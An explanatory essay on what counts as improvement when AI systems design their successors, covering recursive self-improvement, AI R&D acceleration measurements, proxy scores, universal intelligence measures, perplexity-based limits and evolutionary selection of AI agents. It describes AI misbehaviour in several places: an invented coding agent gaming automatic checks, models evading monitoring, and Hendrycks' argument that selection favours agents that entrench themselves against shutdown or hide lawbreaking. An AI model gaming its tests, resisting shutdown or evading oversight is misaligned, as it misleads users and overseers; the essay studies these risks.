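# What counts as improvement when AI systems design their successors and machines do the selecting

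## How do AI systems design their successors, and what selects among the designs?

AI systems now help build later AI systems. They write and speed up training code, prepare training data, run experiments, and rewrite the software through which a language model uses files and tools. These changes can help or do damage, so there has to be some way to select among them. The selection may come from a person who reads the code, a test suite, a second AI system that acts as judge, or competition for users and computing power. A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system designed or modified, and it may design successors of its own. What "better" means for a successor depends a good deal on who or what selects it.

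In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the passage as the starting point for today's talk of AI systems that improve themselves.

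Designing a successor means producing new designs, but a person or a machine also has to judge which ones are better. Good could pass quickly over that second step in 1965 because he assumed a machine that was cleverer than everyone at everything. Real systems started to design parts of their successors well before anyone could assume that.

The feedback can begin before AI research is fully automated. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems that speed up AI research let people run more systems, and faster and more capable ones, which may speed up research again. The effect would probably be largest if AI did all the research, but weaker forms count too, such as AI that curates or creates training data for the next generation of models. Genewein and colleagues think this is plausibly happening already. Such growth can in principle be faster than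 exponential, but frictions usually slow it into an S-curve, and nobody knows when that would happen for AI research.

### The loop

A proposer (the system or process that puts forward a new design) changes code, a prompt, training data, or the training procedure. An evaluator scores the result, and a rule determines what to keep. In the next round, the surviving design is sometimes the one being changed and sometimes the proposer.

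A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary program code that lets the model open files, run commands and keep notes. Suppose an agent passes 120 of the 200 programming tasks in a test suite. It reads the logs of its 80 failures and finds that it kept loading whole files when it needed twenty lines, which left little room for anything else in the limited text the model can take in at once. It rewrites its file viewer to show only the relevant lines, and the new version of the agent passes 130 of the same 200 tasks. A rule such as "keep any version that beats its parent" accepts the new version, which then makes the next edit. These numbers are invented, but *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists a similar file viewer among the changes that came out of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code.

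Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, write the loop in one line:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here Xₖ is whatever the loop changes at round k, which might be the model, the harness or the environment in which the agent works. Φₖ is the feedback. Iₖ is what they call the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The subscript shows that the improver can also change between rounds. If it stays the same, the loop is repeated optimisation, however good the agents become. In recursive self-improvement, the improver must also get better, so that improvements made in one round increase the capacity to make improvements in later rounds. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent can become better at programming without becoming better at improving agents.

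Recursive self-design is a narrower term and an easier one to check. Li and colleagues apply it to an iterative process that meets four conditions:

1. There is a target AI system whose architecture, tools, workflow, prompts, memory or code is open to inspection and modification.
2. An AI-driven process proposes the changes. Random perturbations and patches that people write do not count.
3. An external task or utility function (a rule that turns outcomes into a number) scores the changes, and the scores influence which descendants stay.
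4. The descendants that stay can serve as the starting point for later rounds.

The coding agent above meets all four criteria. Li and colleagues think an agent that only changed how many times it retries a failed task would be a poor example, because it would still work the same way. A new editing tool, or a procedure that ranks several candidate patches before submitting one, is stronger evidence.

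Li and colleagues state explicitly that the conditions do not require a single program to rewrite its own weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network. Developers often leave the underlying model's weights unchanged, and much of an agent's performance depends on the code around the model, so that code is a legitimate target for redesign.

ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some AI companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" when any feedback from AI goes into improving a model, while others use it only when AI does the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. That meets the loose definition, but nothing has yet met the strict one.

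### How far it has gone

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. On the first measure, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. ABC News reports that "leading" here means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

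IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude grader placed them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February. By August, more than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous. The 26% figure is therefore a machine's judgement of who led the work, and it doesn't measure how good the work was.

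METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Taken at face value, that is two years of progress in one, with AI responsible for nine or ten months of the extra year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

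METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the second is right, the same score means somewhat different things depending on who built the model.

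Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this sort of acceleration, which is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because research has been automated. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a sign that it already has. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, go further. They now forecast that some time in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The newest evidence, METR's update of November 20, covers models that anyone can use. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving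 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Other companies are doing similar work. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build a full AI "researcher" by March 2028.

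The phrase "well-defined" recurs for good reason. Anthropic, for example, tests each new model by having it make a piece of training code run faster, which a clock can score. Tom's Hardware reports that the gain rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Salvaggio contrasts such results with an experiment from summer 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference but not yet published. Human researchers graded the attempts. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start over. Models have advanced quickly since, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now, but it still suggests that the loop runs most easily where an automatic check exists.

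### Who sets the criterion

The selecting environment is everything that determines which designs survive, run and produce successors. It includes tests, judges, budgets and competitors. A slightly better design may lose if it costs ten times as much to run.

Liu and colleagues classify feedback by its source: people, the environment (whether a program runs or crashes), AI judges, and mechanisms that revise their own criteria with experience. Regrouping these by who or what sets the criterion, and adding open competition, gives four possibilities.

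| Who sets the criterion | What does the selecting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People, directly | Someone's judgement, case by case | Engineers review the code that Claude writes and decide what to use |
| People, through a fixed test | An automatic score | The Darwin Gödel Machine, which scores each new agent on benchmarks that people chose |
| Machines | Tasks or judges that a machine writes, learns or revises | R-Zero, in which one model makes up the tasks that another has to solve |
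| Nobody | Competition for users, money or computing power | Rival coding agents in an open market |

The first row describes much of the ordinary work in 2026. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer directs and reviews while Claude writes the code. A reviewer can turn down a change for a reason nobody had thought of before. A fixed test can't, because people choose it once and it may then run thousands of times without them, so whatever they left out stays out. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper that describes every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". In the second row, that signal is a test that people wrote and can read.

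In the third row, people give up more control. People wrote the training procedure for R-Zero, as Liu and colleagues describe it, but not the questions. The procedure alternates between training a Challenger, which generates tasks, and a Solver, which attempts them, so the test changes along with the system taking it.

The fourth row is the hardest to fill with a real system, and the market is only an approximation. Each customer has a criterion, but nobody sets one for the whole market, and the agent that spreads is the one more people pay for. A population of agents that copied themselves and competed for computing time would be a purer case, closer to natural selection than to breeding.

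A single agent can be subject to all four kinds of selection. Its maker runs a benchmark before release, an AI judge grades its answers during training, an engineer approves changes to its harness, and after release, customers decide whether to buy it.

### Fitness, true score and proxy

In the earlier example, a coding agent that passed 120 tasks produced a version whose new file viewer raised the score to 130. Suppose the same parent also produced a second version that passes 140, partly by working out what the automatic checks test and writing code that does little beyond satisfying them. The firm has room for ten new agents in the next round. Based on the scores, it lets the second version produce eight and the file-viewer version two.

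Fitness is the number of descendants a design gets, or the share of computing resources that goes to them. If we count only the next round, the second version has a fitness of 8 and the file-viewer version has a fitness of 2. Over many rounds, we would track the whole lineage, meaning a design and all its descendants. Fitness measures the outcome of selection, not the design's worth. If the firm had split the ten places evenly, each version would have had a fitness of 5 with the same code.

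The true score is how good a design is by the standard its makers care about, whether or not anyone can compute it. This firm presumably wants code that does what the customer needed and still works after a year of other people's changes. To measure that, it would have to follow every job for a year, and by then both agents would be long out of date. So it selects using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true score. Here the proxy is the number of tasks passed out of 200.

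If somebody did follow up every job, they might find that the code held up in 66% of cases for the file-viewer version and 58% for its rival. The file-viewer version would then have the higher true score, but the rival would still have the higher fitness, because the firm's rule uses only the proxy, on which the rival scores higher.

Gaps like this between a proxy and what it is meant to measure are common, and people who use the proxy often know about them. Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic adds that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. This does little harm as long as the company only reports the number, and it says it does not reward people for how many lines they write. But a selection rule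 that gave agents more descendants for writing more lines of code would favor agents that write long programs.

The fourth row of the table has no proxy that could be wrong, because nobody measures anything on behalf of the whole. Designs still differ in fitness, since some leave more descendants than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

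## Is a fitter design a better design?

Under the firm's rule, the test-wise agent, which had partly worked out the automatic checks, was fitter than the agent with the new file viewer. Whether it is also the better design depends on what "better" means, and the word has at least five meanings here. A few more invented facts show how a design can be better in one sense but not in another.

| What "better" means | File-viewer agent | Test-wise agent | Which is better |
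|---|---|---|---|
| More descendants | 2 | 8 | Test-wise |
| Higher score on the selecting test | 130 of 200 | 140 of 200 | Test-wise |
| More productive lineage | Best descendant passes 165 after five rounds | Best descendant passes 145 | File-viewer |
| Better by the parent's own goals | Changes 90 lines of existing code per task | Changes 40 lines | Test-wise |
| Better by the standard of the people it serves | Code holds up in 66% of jobs | Code holds up in 58% of jobs | File-viewer |

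To fill in the third row, the firm has to run both lines for five rounds and look at the best agent in each. In the fourth row, we assume the parent's training left it with a strong preference for changing existing code as little as possible. The test-wise agent writes only what it needs to pass the checks, so it satisfies that preference well. An agent that judges changes by its present goals can pass a bad goal to its successor as easily as a good one.

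The first two rows agree only because the firm selects agents by score alone. If its computing budget shrank and the test-wise agent cost five times as much to run, the firm might give that agent three places and the file-viewer agent seven. The file-viewer agent would then be fitter despite its lower score.

Fitness shouldn't settle whether a design is better, even though it is the only row for which nobody has to choose a standard, because improvement would then be guaranteed. If a firm drew lots for the ten places, some agents would still have more descendants than others. The firm would have to call those agents improvements, and it could never find out that its selection was doing harm.

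A design's fitness is also relative only to its current competitors. Suppose three coding agents compete in a market. A takes customers from B because it is cheaper, B takes them from C because it is faster, and C takes them from A because it can handle longer jobs. If A has the market to begin with, C can displace it, then B can displace C, and then A can displace B. Each newcomer was fitter than the agent it displaced, but the steps can't all have been improvements, because A would then have to be better than itself.

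### The charge of circularity

Critics of Darwin also objected that the idea of fitness can be circular. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. If the fittest are by definition the ones that leave the most descendants, the phrase only means that those who leave the most descendants leave the most descendants. The philosopher Karl Popper thought for years that the theory of natural selection was close to a tautology, but withdrew the charge in 1978. Reporting that an AI system's search kept the fittest agents is similarly empty if "fittest" means the agents that the search kept.

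Susan Mills and John Beatty gave the best-known reply in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). A propensity is a tendency that a thing has even if it never shows, as salt is soluble even while it is dry. They define an organism's fitness as the number of offspring we should expect it to have, given its traits and environment. The number it actually has is only evidence of its fitness. In an older example they discuss, lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other goes on to have children. If fitness were the actual number of offspring, the survivor would be much fitter, although no difference between the twins explains the outcome.

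The same thing can happen to two identical copies of an agent. Suppose each has an even chance of leaving ten descendants or four, so the expected number is seven. If a server failure then destroys one copy before the round ends, the actual counts might be ten and zero, but both copies had a fitness of seven. When fitness means the expected number, the claim that the fitter design left more descendants can be false, and when it is true, the design's features help to explain why.

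The expected number of descendants is too simple a measure of fitness, as Beatty and Mills (by then Susan Finsen) acknowledged in 1989. Suppose one design doubles its numbers every round, which gives 1,024 descendants after ten rounds. A second design either multiplies its numbers by five or dies out entirely, with even odds each round. It grows by a factor of 2.5 per round on average, so its expected number after ten rounds is about 9,500. But that average comes entirely from a 1 in 1,024 chance of having nearly ten million descendants, and in every other case the line is extinct. Most people would bet on the first design to survive, so a propensity account needs the whole spread of outcomes and a stated period of time.

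With those repairs, fitness can explain survival without circularity, but it doesn't follow that the survivors are any good. The test-wise agent has a strong tendency to leave descendants under the firm's original rule, even though its code fails more customers.

### Selection of a thing and selection for a property

The firm may know that the test-wise agent tends to win without knowing which of the agent's features makes it win. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed cylinder with several levels, and the holes in each level are smaller than the holes in the one above. The balls inside vary in size, and all the smallest ones are green. When a child shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness, because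 size, not colour, caused the balls to fall through.

We can tell the two apart by changing one property at a time. The small balls still reach the bottom if we paint them red, but a green ball gets stuck if we make it bigger.

The firm can run the same sort of experiment. After several rounds, nearly all its surviving agents write very short patches. To check whether the process rewards concise code, an engineer pads the patches with harmless extra lines and reruns the test. The test-wise agent still passes 140 tasks, so there was no selection for brevity. Then the engineer replaces the checks with new ones that test the same requirements in a different way. The score drops to 118, so a good part of the selection was for knowing the checks. (These numbers are invented too.)

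If the firm had believed it was breeding concise programmers, it would have expected, without reason, that the patches would stay short if the test changed. A property that was only a by-product of selection can vanish as soon as the selecting environment changes.

Researchers have started to study a closely related question quantitatively in language models. Much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and rewards adjust its weights. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during that stage. The researchers care most about misaligned traits, which are tendencies that go against the developers' intentions. If a trait such as deception spreads, developers need to know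 which pressure caused the spread before they can remove that pressure. The researchers write that discussion of this subject has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

### No free lunch

So far every ranking has depended on a particular selecting environment. One way to avoid this might be to look for a design, or a way of finding designs, that does well in every environment.

David Wolpert and William Macready showed in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that a plain average over all of them cannot pick a winner. Their setting is a finite set of candidates and a function *f* that gives each candidate one of finitely many scores. A search method tests *m* different candidates one after another, and may use the scores so far to choose the next candidate. For any two methods a₁ and a₂,

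Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is a sequence of m scores that a method might see, and both sums run over every possible function f. Whatever run of good or bad scores we ask about, the two methods are equally likely to get it on average.

Suppose, for example, that there are three candidate designs, A, B and C, and each is either good (1) or bad (0), so there are eight possible score tables. A developer wants to find a good design but can test only two. The first method always tests A and then B. The second tests A, then tests B if A was good and C if A was bad. The first method fails only on the two tables where A and B are both bad, so it succeeds on six of eight. The second fails only on the two where A and C are both bad, so it also succeeds on six of eight. No other rule for choosing which two to test does better.

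A proposer is a search method in this sense, even when it is a very capable language model. Its proposals are no better than randomly chosen candidates when averaged over every possible way of scoring successors.

The theorem assumes that only the scores matter, that computing time doesn't count, and that testing the same candidate twice counts as one test. Its most important assumption is that every score table counts equally. Suppose A and B share most of their code, so they are either both good or both bad. Only four of the eight tables are then possible. The first method succeeds on two of the four, because testing B after A reveals nothing new, while the second succeeds on three. A little knowledge about how the scores are related has made one method better than the other.

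In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the result holds for a restricted set of equally weighted tables exactly when any reshuffling of the candidates' names leaves the set unchanged. If such a set contains a table in which only A is good, it must also contain the tables in which only B or only C is good. Of the 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from the eight tables above, only 15 qualify, and the share that qualifies shrinks toward zero as candidates are added. No free lunch is therefore a weak argument against any particular claim that one design is better than another, though it does show that every such claim depends on some assumption about the tasks.

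### Universal intelligence

If an equal average over all environments is useless, perhaps an unequal one would work. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence of this kind. It starts from an informal idea, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

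and the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that fixes its next action for any history of actions and observations. The measure looks only at behaviour and ignores how the agent works inside.
- μ is an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. "Computable" means that some computer program could play the part of the environment.
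- V(π, μ) is the total reward we should expect the agent to collect in μ, with later rewards usually counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with every additional bit.

An environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long has a weight of 1/8, and one whose shortest program is 13 bits long has a weight of 1/8,192. A perfect score in the first therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one in the second. This weighting builds Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into the definition. Legg and Hutter argue that the measure ranks simple learning algorithms sensibly. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every environment, but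 it might still serve as the ideal that real tests approximate.

The measure's most serious flaw is its dependence on a reference machine. A reference machine is a universal computer, much like a programming language, and the same environment may have a short program in one language and a long one in another. For many purposes this hardly matters, because changing the machine changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant, however long the string is. Hutter, one of the measure's two inventors, proved with Leike that there is no similar guarantee for intelligence (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015).

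Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, for example "do nothing, ever". They then define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to zero and stays there, which they call going to hell. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight. On that machine it is hardly ever worth doing anything, and "do nothing" scores as close to the maximum as we like.

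The same trick can also give a strong agent a low score. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on the measure as long as both use the same reference machine. But we can define an environment that gives zero reward forever if the first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever otherwise. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards.

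We might try to ban the rigged machines by requiring short translations, so that a program for either the ordinary machine or the new one needs only a few extra bits to run on the other. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds for these translations. Bringing a policy within about 0.001 of the top score takes roughly ten extra bits in one direction. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, and few policies are simpler than doing nothing, so a machine rigged to favour doing nothing could still pass. Leike and Hutter also point out that the test needs an ordinary machine to measure from, so we would still have to choose that machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable average over all machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, but no such average exists.

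Defenders of universal measures reply that realistic environments are structured and don't punish an agent forever for its first action. Similar actions tend to have similar effects, yesterday's regularities mostly hold today, and an agent can undo many of its mistakes. Leike and Hutter's own results give this reply some support. In environments where an agent can always get from any state to any other, a sufficiently patient agent of AIXI's general type approaches the best possible performance even if it starts with bad assumptions. The rigged examples work because the agent expects one wrong move to be fatal, so it never tries the move that would show this belief is false.

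Another repair treats reward and punishment symmetrically. Samuel Alexander and Marcus Hutter showed in 2021 that on machines with the right symmetry, any agent that ignores its rewards gets exactly the middle score, so the do-nothing agent no longer ranks first. Many machines have this symmetry, though, and an agent that does respond to rewards can still score differently from one such machine to another.

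The appeal to structure seems right within limits. A coding agent can usually revert a bad change, and the programs it works on share languages, libraries and habits, so "better at ordinary software work" is a meaningful claim. The claim is less safe for an agent that can also delete a customer's records or send an email. Somebody has to decide which environments are realistic and how much each counts, and a different decision can change the ranking.

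### The argument over perplexity

Prediction avoids some of this problem. Leike and Hutter note that a universal predictor with the wrong reference machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent never sees the results of the actions it avoided. So if a single number is to represent capability, a prediction score is a natural candidate.

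In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of text. Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If a model gives probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, that token's surprise is −log₂ p bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that this is also the minimum number of bits needed to encode the token using the model's predictions. If the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average, 2 bits, is the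 model's loss, and the perplexity is 2² = 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

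Under the proposal, labs would also adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) reported this on November 30 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

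Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, calls loss an excellent research tool, and says that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The biggest limitation is that developers measure loss on the raw model before reinforcement learning, so they miss whatever that later stage adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

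| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

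Kaplan also thinks the number would be easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a lab could stay within a limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. A limit on loss alone would also give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage for misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit would become part of the selecting environment described above, and it would select for capability that doesn't show up in loss.

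In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to the leading companies' closed models, especially once a cap had pushed everyone to look for gains elsewhere. Still, halving the speed would be a large effect for such a crude policy.

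The period Kaplan's examples come from also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress in that time came from later stages of training. Because these models hardly differed in loss, it was bound to look like a poor guide to their capability. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, so it may track capability better now than the table suggests. The amount of computing power used in training, the other obvious candidate for a single number, also has problems. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity because efficiency gains are a large part of the recent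 acceleration.

Perplexity isn't yet a shared measure. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's set of test text is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. This is a milder version of the problem with the reference machine, since a model can look better or worse depending on the choice of text. In Ivanov's data, at least, the trend was much the same on code, web pages and miscellaneous text.

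Capability scores don't have a fixed unit either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same rise in temperature. The scores rank o1 above GPT-4o and o3 above o1, but the first gain, of 15.5 points, was not necessarily more than twice as big an improvement as the second, of 6.5.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training is complete, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A model that gets better at evading monitoring is more capable but worse for the people who rely on that monitoring.

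## Does AI development meet the conditions for evolution by selection?

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world, and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Early writers who made such predictions often assumed that evolution progresses towards greater intelligence. Recent writers start from a stricter definition of evolution, which we can check against what AI developers do.

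The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the definition in 1970. A population evolves by natural selection when it meets three conditions:

1. **Variation.** Individuals differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Differences in fitness.** Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. **Heredity.** Fitness runs in families, so the offspring of those that reproduce more also tend to reproduce more.

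The firm's coding agents meet the conditions for evolution by selection, which don't require DNA or even life. The agents have different code, and the firm's rule gives some of them more descendants than others. Each new agent starts as an edited copy of its parent, so skill at passing the automatic checks is inherited. If the firm instead wrote ten new agents from scratch every round, it could still keep the best one, but the fiftieth round would on average be no better than the first.

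What plays the part of genes depends on the system.

| System | Genes | Offspring | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent that edits its own harness | The harness code | An edited copy of the agent | One round of editing and testing |
| A company's successive models | Architecture, training data and training code, sometimes the weights too | The next model | One release |
| Agents that differ only in their instructions | The written instructions | An agent with a reworded version | One replacement |

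Heredity can also be too exact for evolution. When an AI system copies its own weight file, the copy is identical to the original, so selection has no differences to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) notes that earlier work on AI self-replication meant copying weights, and concludes that such a system can multiply but can't evolve.

Hintze therefore tested small language models that reproduce imperfectly. Each model's "genome" is a program that trains a new model to recite the program's own text. Mistakes in the recital are the mutations. In the first lineage Hintze followed, 43 of 60 offspring over three generations were exact copies, and every mistake broke the program. Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. One model changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment and still worked. All 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake, as did all 20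 offspring of one of those. In further experiments, selection improved such models.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to meet all three conditions with a full-sized model. Each of their populations had 20 agents that ran on the same version of Claude and differed only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Every round, the agents answered an arithmetic question about five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined them 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token written. Agents started with 1,000 units, and those that fell below zero dropped out. A model created each replacement by rewording the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the payment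 rule, got no feedback and had no memory.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen to 10%, and the average answer had shrunk from 309 tokens to 160. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lost 60 and lasted until its seventeenth. Models are more accurate at long multiplication when they write out the steps, so prompts that led to short answers also led to wrong ones. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* brevity and selection *of* inaccurate agents. In eight of the ten runs of this market, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

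AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, at least when researchers arrange it. Whether ordinary AI development meets them in a way that matters is harder to settle.

### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will, and that the result will be bad for people. The argument goes:

1. AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions, and competition may make natural selection a dominant force in it.
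2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

It is easy to accept that AI development meets the conditions. Companies, armies and private users will want different agents for different jobs, so there will be variation. Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, needs only some resemblance between one version and the next. A model trained from scratch still inherits the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks supports this with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes the average of a trait, which doesn't require literal copying. People also buy, copy and imitate some systems more than others, so systems differ in fitness.

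But a process can meet the conditions and still matter very little, so Hendrycks also has to show that selection will overpower developers' intentions. His argument relies on competition. A company whose staff check every decision its agents make is slower than a rival that has stopped checking, and after a year without mistakes, the checks look like waste. He thinks the history of AI already shows this pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers adopted deep learning because it gave them far more capable systems, even though they understood those systems much less well.

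By selfish behaviour, Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without intending to, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Suppose a business uses two AI agents, one that it can switch off with a click and another so entangled in daily operations that stopping it would stop the business. The second is more likely to survive a budget cut, whatever its goals. Similarly, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has every option open to an agent told never to break it, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more for its owner.

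Animals evolve to help one another mostly when they are related or can expect help in return. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems far more capable than humans. Even selfish humans depend on other people to get things done, but such systems might eventually not need people at all.

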